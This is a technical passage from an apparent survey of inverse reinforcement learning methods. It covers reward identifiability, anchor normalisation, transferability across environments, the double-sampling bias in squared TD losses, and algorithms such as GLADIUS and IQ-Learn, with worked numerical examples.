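Both rewards also give the same prediction for how the demonstrator would respond to losing an option. If R is forbidden in state 2, both imply that the demonstrator will choose R in state 1 with probability 0.33. The shaping terms still cancel because removing an action does not change where the other actions lead. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate effects of this kind, in which the agent replans with fewer actions.

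If the actions start to lead to different states, the state-value terms no longer cancel. With r = ln π, however, every state has value zero in any environment, because the calculation of those values doesn't use the transition probabilities or γ. Using the log-policy as the reward therefore gives the same prediction as behavioural cloning, that the demonstrator will keep choosing actions as before however the environment changes.

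### Fixing the free numbers by assumption

Economists usually set the level of the reward in each state by specifying one action's reward in advance. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, this anchor action is replacing the engine. Magnac and Thesmar proved that one anchor per state is enough to identify the whole reward.

Kang gives a short proof. Let a_s be the anchor in state s, with r(s,a_s) = 0, and take β = 1. The Boltzmann formula gives Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + ln π(a_s|s), while the Bellman equation gives Q(s,a_s) = γ E[V(s′)|s,a_s]. Equating the two yields

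V(s) = −ln π(a_s|s) + γ E[V(s′)|s,a_s].

This has the form of an ordinary on-policy Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and earns −ln π(a_s|s) each time, and it has one solution. Given V, Q(s,a) = V(s) + ln π(a|s), and subtracting γ E[V(s′)] from Q(s,a) gives the reward.

In the example, let L be the anchor. L ends the episode in both states, so V(2) = −ln 0.1 = 2.303 and V(1) = −ln 0.2 = 1.609. Then r(1,R) = 1.609 − 0.223 − 0.9 × 2.303 = −0.686, which is the soft answer from before. Setting the Q-values of L to zero there meant assuming that L has zero reward.

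An anchor has to be an action whose reward someone knows and that the demonstrator takes often enough to measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* relaxes both requirements with a method called GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward). The user specifies an average reward for each state:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where μ is a chosen distribution over actions and g a chosen function. Putting all of μ on one action recovers the anchor method. GenPQR first estimates ln π with a classifier. It then solves

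F(s,a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ μ(b|s′) F(s′,b) ]

for an auxiliary function F, and returns r(s,a) = F(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) F(s,b) + g(s). The equation for F is linear and only needs solving once, since the policy μ never changes.

GenPQR improves most on anchor-based estimation when the anchor action is rare. In simulations with 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut the anchor observations from about 6,400 to 800. The mean squared error of DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns only from the anchor observations, rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor action's true reward was zero in these simulations, so the experiment measures estimation error but not the effect of choosing a wrong anchor.

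Another option is to measure g from a separate dataset that records states and average outcomes under the same policy. Setting μ = π makes g(s) the average outcome in each state, so the levels come from evidence about rewards, which the demonstrations do not contain. With 20 actions and 5,000 such trajectories, the error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with an anchor. With only 100 trajectories, the two methods did about equally well.

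Without any such knowledge, one can still choose a reward by a mathematical rule. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the unique member of the family with the smallest average squared reward, weighting states and actions by how often the demonstrator visits them. They describe this as selecting a representative and do not claim that the chosen reward is the demonstrator's own. Regularisers, as in IQ-Learn, and priors, as in AVRIL, can also favour one reward over others that explain the behaviour equally well.

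Belomestny and colleagues show that almost all the statistical error comes from estimating the policy, and little from the selection step. When the soft Q-function has m degrees of smoothness over a d-dimensional state, the squared error shrinks roughly as N^(−2m/(2m+d)) in the number of observations N. No estimator can improve on that rate, even when the potential is known. With m = 2 and d = 10, halving the squared error requires about eleven times as much data.

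The table applies these rules to the example. The least-squares row uses the action counts from the 100 episodes as weights. The last column gives the probability that an agent with an entropy bonus would choose R in state 1 if the way to state 2 were closed, so that R there also ended the episode.

| Rule | r(1,L) | r(1,R) | r(2,L) | r(2,R) | Probability of R in state 1 after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
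| Log-policy | −1.609 | −0.223 | −2.303 | −0.105 | 0.80 |
| L earns zero | 0 | −0.686 | 0 | 2.197 | 0.33 |
| R earns zero | −1.291 | 0 | −2.197 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Rewards average zero in each state | −0.151 | 0.151 | −1.099 | 1.099 | 0.58 |
| Least squares | −0.753 | 0.188 | −1.808 | 0.389 | 0.72 |

Every row gives the observed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 before the closure, but the predictions afterwards range from 0.33 to 0.80. Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which behaviour the model can fit. For predictions about a changed environment, however, it is an assumption about what the demonstrator wants, and it can be wrong.

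### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to remove the freedom is to assume that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. The immediate reward then cancels when comparing two actions in the same state, which leaves

(1/β) ln[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ ( E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,b] ).

If the reward depends only on the state, any preference between actions has to come from where they lead. This gives more equations than unknown state values, so the data can contradict the assumption. In the example they do, because both actions in state 2 end the episode and would be equally likely under a state-only reward, but the demonstrator chooses R with probability 0.9.

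When a state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues show when it is unique up to a constant. With deterministic transitions, two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. It is not unique in a task that always alternates between day and night, because no state leads to both. Adding c to the reward of every day state and subtracting c/γ from that of every night state leaves the policy unchanged, because each night's discounted subtraction cancels the previous day's addition. The result extends to random transitions if the available actions vary the next-state probabilities enough.

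Adversarial IRL (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's, using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), in which g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. According to Kang, a perfectly trained score equals ln π, which one could estimate directly from the demonstrated actions. Separating g from h still requires a state-only reward and suitable transitions, neither of which adversarial training provides.

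### Evidence from a second environment

Observing the same demonstrator under different conditions can replace some of these assumptions with data. Suppose that the closure in the example really happens and the demonstrator now chooses R in state 1 with probability 0.335. The gap between the two Q-values was 1.386 when R led to state 2, and is now ln(0.335/0.665) = −0.686. It has fallen by 2.072, which is the discounted value of state 2, so V(2) = 2.072/0.9 = 2.303. This gives r(2,L) = 0 and r(2,R) = 2.197, which leaves only the row of the table in which L earns zero.

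The only number left undetermined is a constant added to both rewards in state 1. Changing it has no observable effect, because neither environment ever leads back to state 1. It would matter only in a third environment where the agent could return there.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that demonstrations from two agents with the same reward but different transitions or discount factors identify it up to a constant, as long as the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how this can fail. Shaping with one potential in the first environment may change the reward in exactly the same way as shaping with another potential in the second, in which case demonstrations from the two environments cannot reveal the change. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability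 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement into a matrix test. Each environment has |S| directions in which shaping can move the reward. Together, the two sets must span 2|S| − 1 dimensions, so that they share only the direction that adds a constant everywhere.

Changing the discount factor works for the same reason as changing the transitions. At γ = 0.5, the demonstrator would give state 2 less weight when choosing in state 1, and the change in behaviour would reveal state 2's value. In practice, though, it is harder to make a driver less patient than to close a road. A deadline is a more natural source of variation, because the demonstrator's choices shift as it approaches. When the reward stays the same over time and the final payoff is known, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which those shifts identify the reward up to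 a constant.

### When a recovered reward transfers

These theorems assume that the demonstrator's policy is known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where it is estimated from a finite sample. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, planning with it gives a policy whose value under the true reward is within ε of optimal. Both values include the entropy bonus.

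The recovered reward can be badly wrong even when two environments pass the matrix test. In one small example, there are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, with γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first training environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a tiny amount. The actions have almost no effect on the next state in either environment, so the demonstrator chooses nearly at random. The negative of the true reward explains these choices just as well as the true reward in the first environment and almost as well in the second, so the two rewards are hard to tell apart with a finite sample.

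Now put the agent in an environment where it can stay in state 0 or move to state 1 permanently. With the true reward it leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, and with the reversed reward only 0.04. Averaged over the two starting states, the loss is 4.81 out of a possible 16.2. (The published formula places the choice in state 1, but the published loss of 4.81 matches a choice in state 0.)

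The matrix test gives a yes or a no, when what matters is how nearly the two environments share a second direction of shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with the second principal angle θ₂ between the two sets of directions. The first angle is always zero, because of the shared constant. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, it transfers to every environment with

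ε = ε̂ / [ η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ],

where η and σ depend on the regulariser and the problem. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the guaranteed loss about four times larger. In their grid-world tests with demonstrators facing wind from different directions, stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer.

The bound is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting losses. With an entropy bonus, it contains the factors |A|^(2+h) and exp(2Rh/τ), where h = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the temperature. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, the product of these factors is about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present the result as a worst-case sufficient condition and acknowledge that the constants tend to be large.

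A reward learned from a single environment has a weaker guarantee. It transfers approximately to environments whose transitions are close to the original, and the loss grows with the largest principal angle between the original and new transitions. When the transitions differ more, using the reward can do worse than copying the demonstrated behaviour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and evaluated it on 1,000 new sets of transitions. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In one, the ten environments all differ from each other to a similar degree, and in the other the differences are uneven.

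| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With one training environment, the cloned policy beat the recovered reward in both columns. So the usual argument that rewards transfer better than behaviour depends on having varied evidence, or a sound assumption in its place. Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into two parts, one of which shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so only a different set of environments can reduce it.

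The method chooses the environment for the next demonstration by estimating which one would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. On 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

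## Penalising Bellman errors alongside the likelihood

In practice, an algorithm has to learn the demonstrator's policy and the reward together, from a finite log. Stated exactly, this is a constrained optimisation problem. Let r_θ be a reward function with adjustable parameters θ, and set β = 1. The algorithm chooses θ and Q to

maximise Σ ln π_Q(a|s) over the recorded actions,

subject to Q(s,a) = r_θ(s,a) + γ E[V_Q(s′)] for every state and action.

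Here π_Q is the Boltzmann policy for Q, and V_Q(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,b)) is the soft value. Each reward has exactly one soft Q-function, so choosing θ also determines Q.

### The nested fixed point

John Rust solved this problem in 1987 for a model of bus-engine replacement. His nested fixed-point algorithm plans for each proposed reward r_θ in an inner loop, which applies the soft Bellman equation until Q stops changing. An outer loop scores the demonstrations under that Q and moves θ in the direction that raises their likelihood. Q varies smoothly with θ, so the outer loop can follow a gradient, and the estimates have the usual large-sample efficiency of maximum likelihood.

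Kang considers this approach statistically right but difficult to carry out. The inner loop must solve the planning problem that makes IRL computationally demanding, and this requires the transition probabilities. If those are estimated separately, errors in the estimate affect every fixed-point calculation. Dividing ten continuous variables into 20 levels each already gives about ten trillion states.

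Su and Judd (2012) removed the inner loop by having a constrained optimiser solve for θ and Q together, so the Bellman equation has to hold only at the final answer. They reported a large gain in speed, which Rawat and Rust attribute to a slow inner solver in the nested method used for comparison. When the nested method uses Newton's method instead, the two methods take about the same time, and the nested method is faster on test problems with large samples. Both still require the transition probabilities.

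### Turning the constraint into a penalty

A penalty is easier to combine with neural networks. Define the Bellman error as

B(s,a) = r_θ(s,a) + γ E[V_Q(s′)] − Q(s,a),

and minimise

−(average log-likelihood) + λ × (average of B(s,a)²)

over θ and Q at the same time. Rawat and Rust describe an estimator of this form by Luo and Sang (2024), in which Q is a flexible function that gains parameters as the sample grows. Each gradient step improves the reward and the Q-function a little, and nobody has to solve a planning problem along the way. AVRIL has a similar structure but scores the mismatch with a log-density instead of a square.

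At λ = 0 the objective is behavioural cloning, and as λ grows the solution approaches that of the constrained problem. For values in between, violating the Bellman equation can increase the likelihood. Training then produces two rewards, r_θ and the reward implied by Q, which differ by the Bellman error B.

The penalty has an effect only if something restricts the reward. An unrestricted reward can match any Q-function, so B is zero everywhere and the method reduces to cloning for every value of λ. Economists usually restrict the reward to a few parameters or use anchor actions.

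Even with a restricted reward, the Bellman error can be small when the overall level of Q is far off. Adding a constant C to every Q-value changes B by only (1 − γ)C. If γ = 0.99 and the solution was exact, a shift of 10 changes B by 0.1 and raises the squared error from 0 to 0.01. The shift does not change behaviour. Nguyen (2025), cited by Rawat and Rust, gets more accurate policies by subtracting the Bellman error at a reference state from the errors at all other states. This removes the common level from the fit and leaves the differences between states.

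The same objective can recover a demonstrator's beliefs about the environment if the reward is assumed known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) allowed that these beliefs might be wrong. They fitted a Q-function to the demonstrator's actions, together with a model of the transitions the demonstrator believed in, and penalised squared soft Bellman errors computed with that model. A person who steers a simulated spacecraft badly, for example, may have sensible goals but a wrong idea of how the craft responds. Rawat and Rust describe an economic study of professional tennis servers that likewise assumes the reward, winning the game, and infers what the servers believe about their chances.

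### The bias from a single next state

B contains an expectation over next states, but a log records only one next state for each action. The obvious substitute is the TD error,

X = r(s,a) + γV_Q(s′) − Q(s,a),

which is the reward minus the TD value δ. For a fixed state and action, the average of X over next states is B, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error. Its square does not give an unbiased estimate of the squared error. For any random quantity, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Only V_Q(s′) is random here, so

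E[X²] = B² + γ² Var(V_Q(s′)).

The last term depends on Q, so minimising squared TD errors lowers the Bellman error but also flattens the value function, making the values of possible next states more similar than they should be. This is known as the double-sampling problem because sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would solve it, as the product of their TD errors averages to B². In a small finite problem, the log contains such a pair whenever the demonstrator repeats an action in the same state, but with continuous states such pairs almost never occur.

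A new example shows how large the effect can be. State 1 has one action, which has zero reward and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In both states, the demonstrator chooses L and R equally often, and either choice ends the episode. Suppose we know that the reward for L is 10 in state 2 and 0 in state 3. Equal frequencies mean that L and R have equal Q-values in each state, and nothing follows either action, so R must have the same rewards as L.

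With γ = 0.9 and the correct Q-values, the soft values of states 2 and 3 are 10.693 and 0.693, because having two equally good actions adds ln 2. Their average is 5.693, so the action in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 5.693 = 5.124. Its Bellman error is zero, but its TD error is 0.9 × 10.693 − 5.124 = 4.5 when the next state is 2 and −4.5 when it is 3. The squared TD error is 20.25 in both cases, which equals γ² times the variance of the next state's soft value, 0.81 × 25.

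Now let the squared TD errors choose the Q-values. Take λ to be very small, so that the likelihood keeps L and R equal within each state and the penalty decides only the levels. Let x be the Q-value of both actions in state 2, and y that of both actions in state 3. The demonstrator takes L in state 2 in a quarter of all episodes, and likewise in state 3. R adds nothing to the penalty, because its reward is free to adjust. With the best Q-value for state 1, the loss per episode is

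0.81 × ((x − y)/2)² + ¼(x − 10)² + ¼y².

The minimum is at x = 6.91 and y = 3.09.

| Q-values | State 2 | State 3 | Squared TD loss | Squared Bellman loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 0 | 20.25 | 0 |
| Lowest squared TD loss | 6.91 | 3.09 | 7.73 | 4.78 |
| No difference between states | 5 | 5 | 12.50 | 12.50 |

The correct answer has the highest TD loss of the three. The fitted reward for R is 6.91 in state 2 and 3.09 in state 3, a difference of 3.82 when the true difference is 10. These are averages over the true probabilities, so a longer log would give the same result. Reducing λ further would not help either, because the likelihood does not depend on the levels, so even a weak penalty determines them.

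When no rewards are known, a free reward function can make B zero for every Q, so the only part of the penalty that Q can influence is the bias, γ² times the variance. One way to make the variance zero is to give every state the value zero, which makes the reward ln π(a|s). A squared TD penalty with an unrestricted reward can therefore return the log-policy as the reward.

The bias vanishes when each action has only one possible next state, since a single sample then equals the expectation. This is true of board puzzles and of text generation, where the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. The bias also vanishes if the possible next states all have the same value, as they would in the example if both states were worth 5.693.

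A common remedy in deep reinforcement learning is to compute V(s′) from a frozen copy of Q, called a target network, and update the copy periodically. The variance then no longer depends on the Q-function being trained, so it stops distorting each fit. But the sequence of fits may not converge. Kang gives an example with two states and no rewards, in which state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and γ = 0.99. The model assigns the states the values w and 2w, so it can represent the correct answer with w = 0. If 99% of the data come from state 1, ordinary TD updates push w away from zero. This still happens with a target network. Both states have the target 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, and the least-squares fit changes w to 1.94w, so w almost doubles with every update of the copy.

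### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the bias by estimating the variance and subtracting it. The variance of a quantity is the smallest mean squared error that any constant prediction of it can achieve. So let a second function ζ(s,a) predict V_Q(s′) from the state and action. The squared Bellman error becomes

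B² = max over ζ of E[ X² − γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,a))² ].

The best ζ is the expected next-state value, E[V_Q(s′)]. When the two squares are multiplied out, the V_Q(s′)² terms cancel and the rest is linear in V_Q(s′), so one sampled next state is now enough for an unbiased estimate. In the example, the corrected loss is 20.25 − 20.25 = 0 for the correct Q-values and 4.78 for the flattened ones, so the correct Q-values again have the lower loss.

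The reward r(s,a) inside X is still unknown for most actions. Kang and colleagues therefore apply the Bellman term only to the anchor action a_s, whose reward r(s,a_s) they assume is known. The full problem is

min over Q, max over ζ of the average of

−ln π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a_s] × { (r(s,a_s) + γV_Q(s′) − Q(s,a_s))² − γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,a_s))² },

where 1[a = a_s] equals 1 if the demonstrator took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The likelihood again fixes the differences between Q-values and the anchor their level, and the correct Q-function minimises both terms at once. With unlimited data and a flexible enough Q, any positive weight on the Bellman term would therefore give the same answer, and the published objective uses a weight of 1.

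Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between the two functions:

1. Draw two batches of transitions (s, a, s′) from the log.
2. Hold Q fixed and take a gradient step that brings ζ(s,a) closer to V_Q(s′). This step uses all recorded actions, not only anchors.
3. Hold ζ fixed and take a gradient step on Q that lowers the negative log-likelihood plus the corrected anchor term.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for a set number of rounds.
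5. Return the reward r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

The last step needs no transition model because ζ already estimates the expected next-state value. If transitions are deterministic, step 2 is unnecessary and V_Q(s′) replaces ζ in the reward formula. Q is also free of the bias when the anchor action is the only one with a deterministic outcome, for example because it always ends the episode. ζ is then needed only to compute the rewards of the other actions.

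Only some later uses of the recovered reward require a transition model. Kang and colleagues point out that an analyst can predict the effect of a new payment by adding it to the reward and running an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the same log. If the intervention changes which states actions lead to, the analyst has to estimate the transitions.

The objective is not convex in the parameters of Q, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor solution. The convergence proof rests on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires some c > 0 with

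½‖∇f‖² ≥ c (f − f_min).

The gradient of f is nonzero wherever f is above its minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum. The sum of two functions with this property does not always have it. Kang explains that the sum does here because the two terms control complementary directions.

The theorem has three main conditions: the class of Q-functions must contain the true one, the step sizes must shrink in proportion to 1/t, and the parameters must be able to move the outputs of Q and ζ independently at every data point where these functions are evaluated. It also needs an inequality under which a low objective value implies an accurate Q. The error in Q then has a statistical part of order N^(−1/2) in the number of observations and, at best, an optimisation part of order T^(−1/4) in the number of gradient steps. At these rates, halving the statistical part takes four times as much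 data, and halving the optimisation part takes sixteen times as many steps.

The third condition is demanding. A linear model needs at least as many features as there are distinct evaluation points, so ordinary small models fail. Very wide neural networks can satisfy it, but if ζ can match any set of targets and every state-action pair in the log occurs only once, a fully trained ζ reproduces each recorded V_Q(s′) exactly. The correction is then zero, and the objective reverts to the biased squared TD error. The published bound relies on a separate stability argument to extend the result to new data. In practice, the correction works only to the extent that ζ averages over similar transitions instead of memorising them, so early stopping or some other restraint on ζ is important.

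An inaccurate ζ makes the Bellman error look smaller than it is. If ζ's prediction is off by e, the objective subtracts γ²e² too much.

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulations of Rust's bus problem and on a version with a very large state space. They report that it matched or outperformed existing methods in both, and that its advantage was greatest in large state spaces, where estimating the transition probabilities becomes infeasible. As with GenPQR, the anchor's reward is known in these simulations, so they cannot show how a wrong anchor would affect the results.

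### Recovering the reward in stages

The alternative to joint training is to fit Q first, freeze it, and then compute the reward. This avoids the double-sampling bias. With Q fixed, the variance of V_Q(s′) is a constant, and fitting a reward to the TD values δ = Q(s,a) − γV_Q(s′) by regression gives their average, which is the implied reward. However, no later stage can correct an error in Q.

Since Hotz and Miller (1993), economists have worked in stages, first estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and then using them to find the reward. Rawat and Rust explain that when the reward is linear in K features, the second stage requires solving K + 1 linear systems once, instead of a planning problem for every candidate reward. Noise in the estimated probabilities makes the result less precise than the nested method's. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) found a version in which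 this noise has no first-order effect in large samples, because small changes to an optimal policy barely alter its value. They also replace the first-stage probabilities with those of the fitted policy and repeat. If this process converges, it gives the same estimate as the nested method.

Chen and colleagues use three stages, for continuous actions, and run each one only once.

The first stage trains a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into demonstrator-like actions through many small corrections. These corrections estimate the score, ∇_a ln π(a|s), the direction in which an action becomes more typical of the demonstrator. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator with temperature τ, the score equals the action-gradient of Q/τ plus the score of the reference policy. A Q network learns to match this gradient, with an extra term that keeps the Q-values of demonstrated actions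 above those of slightly perturbed ones. A second network then learns V from the condition that exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ) averages to 1 over actions from the reference policy.

Errors can enter at each of these steps. The diffusion model learns the score of actions with noise added, which matches the demonstrator's own score only when the noise is small. Comparing two distant actions means adding up gradients along the path between them, so small errors in the same direction accumulate. The exponential in the condition for V then weights overestimates more than underestimates. If τ = 1 and Q has independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, V is about 0.5 too high. When Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with another generative model, flow matching, and trained it for the same number of epochs, the recovered rewards were worse. They suggest that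 the scores were less accurate and that this error passed through Q to the reward.

Since gradients with respect to actions do not reveal the level of Q in each state, the second stage adds an offset b(s) to both Q and V. It chooses b to make the squared TD values small, with a mild penalty on b itself and a term that pulls Q towards zero in absorbing states. Chen and colleagues describe this as enforcing consistency with the dynamics. Any offset, however, gives a reward that satisfies the Bellman equation. The stage is better understood as a preference for small rewards, much like the least-squares rule. It also brings back the double-sampling bias, because b is still changing:

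E[δ²] = (implied reward)² + γ² Var(V(s′) + b(s′)).

In a random environment, the offsets would therefore make the possible next states look too similar. The published tests would not reveal this problem because they use simulated robots and mazes, where the outcomes of actions have little randomness.

The third stage fits a reward network to the TD values, after clipping extreme ones, so errors from the earlier stages carry over to the reward. If Q and V are each within ε of their true values, the implied reward is within (1 + γ)ε of the true reward. This error can be large relative to the reward, because Q-values add up rewards over many steps. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a Q-value of 100, so errors of 1% in Q and V can shift the reward by 1.99, about twice its true size.

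Even so, the method did well on the six tasks. Chen and colleagues compared each recovered reward with the true one on the same states and actions:

| Method | Average linear correlation | Average rank correlation | Hours on the large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage method | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.80 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 13.33 |
| DIFO (adversarial, with a diffusion model) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 7.73 |
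| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 6.88 |
| DRAIL (adversarial, with a diffusion model) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.05 |

The 1.80 hours include training the diffusion policy. Removing the offset worsened results on every task in the ablation, so the preference for small rewards seems to have suited these environments. Performance fell with half or a quarter of the demonstrations, which fits the method's design, since its later stages depend entirely on the first.

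Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, also regresses the reward on the TD values of a fixed Q-function, but then refits Q to the new reward and repeats. Park uses regression because the likelihood depends on the reward only through Q, so its gradient with respect to the reward is zero while Q is fixed.

The Q-step minimises half the squared TD error plus a conservative term,

α { E[ln Σ exp(Q(s,b))] − E[Q(s,a)] },

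whose purpose is to hold down the values of actions missing from the data. The expression in braces is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. When the data are demonstrations, the Q-step therefore minimises the penalised objective with λ = 1/(2α), except that it takes next-state values from a frozen copy of Q. An error in Q gets another chance at correction in the next round, which the three-stage method does not offer.

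Repeating the steps does not determine the level of Q. Park proves convergence to a unique reward by assuming that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. This assumption fails in a deterministic environment if the two starting rewards differ by potential shaping. The Q-functions fitted to them differ by the potential Φ(s), since neither the TD errors nor the conservative term changes, so the next two rewards differ by the same shaping and are no closer than before. The assumption can hold only if the class of rewards excludes such differences. Otherwise, the starting point influences which reward the method recovers. Park reports better results than behavioural cloning and ValueDICE on simulated robots, but one cannot tell from good control in the original environment which of the shaped rewards the method recovered.

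## Replacing the reward by the Q-function: IQ-Learn and its successors

Penalised methods use two rewards during training, the fitted one and the one implied by Q. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), short for inverse soft-Q learning, drops the fitted one. It trains a single Q-function and uses Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] wherever the objective contains a reward. The Bellman equation then holds throughout training, and there is no consistency weight λ to choose. However, many Q-functions are consistent with the same behaviour, so the recovered reward depends on a separate penalty on its size.

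### From a game to a single function

Ho and Ermon, who introduced GAIL, expressed maximum-entropy IRL as a game between a reward and a policy:

max over r, min over π of { E_D[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r) }.

E_D and E_π average over the state-action pairs that the demonstrator and the learner visit, with later visits discounted. H(π) is the discounted entropy of the learner's policy, and ψ(r) is a convex penalty on the reward. Maximising over r finds a reward that separates the demonstrator from the learner, while minimising over π finds the policy that collects the most reward and entropy. Solving the game directly brings back the planning loop, since the best policy must be recomputed for each new reward.

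Garg and colleagues reduce the game to one function in three steps, with β = 1:

1. Replace the reward by Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)], where V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s)]. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so the search still covers every reward.
2. Simplify the learner's total. Over the learner's own visits, reward plus entropy averages to V^π(s) − γV^π(s′). Values at successive steps cancel, which leaves E_π[r] + H(π) = (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)].
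3. Solve for the policy. For a fixed Q, the best policy is the Boltzmann policy, which turns V^π(s) into V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,b)).

Suppose that ψ averages some function g of the reward over the demonstrated pairs, and write φ(x) = x − g(x). The game becomes an ordinary maximisation of

J(Q) = E_D[ φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]) ] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].

V is convex in Q, so the implied reward is concave in Q, and J is concave as long as φ is concave and nondecreasing. If Q is stored as a table with a separate value for each state and action, every local maximum of J is therefore a global maximum. This guarantee does not hold when Q is a neural network, because J is not concave in the network's weights. With continuous actions, the sum in V(s) becomes an intractable integral, so IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate the Boltzmann policy.

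### The choice of penalty and the coefficient α

For a fixed learner, the best reward for each state-action pair satisfies φ′(r) = w, where w = d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a) is how often the learner visits the pair relative to the demonstrator. The penalty thus determines both how the reward depends on w and which divergence the learner minimises:

| Restriction on the reward | Divergence between learner and demonstrator | Best reward |
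|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty r²/(4α) | α times χ² | 2α(1 − w) |
| φ(x) = −exp(−x) | Reverse KL, up to a constant | −ln w |
| Reward between −½ and ½ | Total variation | ½ if w < 1, −½ if w > 1 |
| Limited slope | Wasserstein-1 | No simple formula |

The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the demonstrator's distribution. On a simulated lunar lander with one demonstration, Garg and colleagues found that the χ², Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences worked about equally well. The usual form of the KL did worse, though two other forms of the same KL did better.

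Most later work builds on the χ² version, for which φ(x) = x − x²/(4α). A larger α means a weaker penalty, although Garg and colleagues also write the penalty as αr² in one place, which reverses the meaning of α. The best reward never exceeds 2α but has no lower limit. Because φ decreases beyond x = 2α, J can lose its concavity where Q implies rewards above 2α, but Garg and colleagues prove that the solution lies outside that region.

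### What remains without the penalty

Remove the penalty, so that φ(x) = x, and suppose that demonstrations are the only data. The cancellation in step 2 works for any policy's visits, including the demonstrator's, so (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] = E_D[V(s) − γV(s′)]. Substituting this into J gives

E_D[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − E_D[V(s) − γV(s′)] = E_D[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_D[ln π(a|s)].

This is the log-likelihood, so the method reduces to behavioural cloning. The next states and the discount factor have dropped out, and the Bellman substitution adds nothing. This also holds for finite data if the algorithm estimates both averages from the same recorded data, because the terms then cancel within each transition. The Q-values still imply a reward, but its level in each state depends on arbitrary details such as the network's initialisation.

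Restoring the χ² penalty gives the loss

−E_D[ln π(a|s)] + (1/4α) E_D[(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])²].

This is the penalised objective for joint training, with the reward fixed at zero and λ = 1/(4α). IQ-Learn satisfies the Bellman equation by construction, yet its offline version still minimises squared Bellman errors, computed with a reward of zero. Garg and colleagues note that the same loss appears in conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, when all rewards are zero.

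In the two-state example, minimising this loss over the 100 episodes gives the following rewards and choice probabilities:

| α | r(1,L) | r(1,R) | r(2,L) | r(2,R) | Probability of R in state 1 | Probability of R in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | 0.10 | −1.03 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −0.69 | 0.17 | −1.65 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
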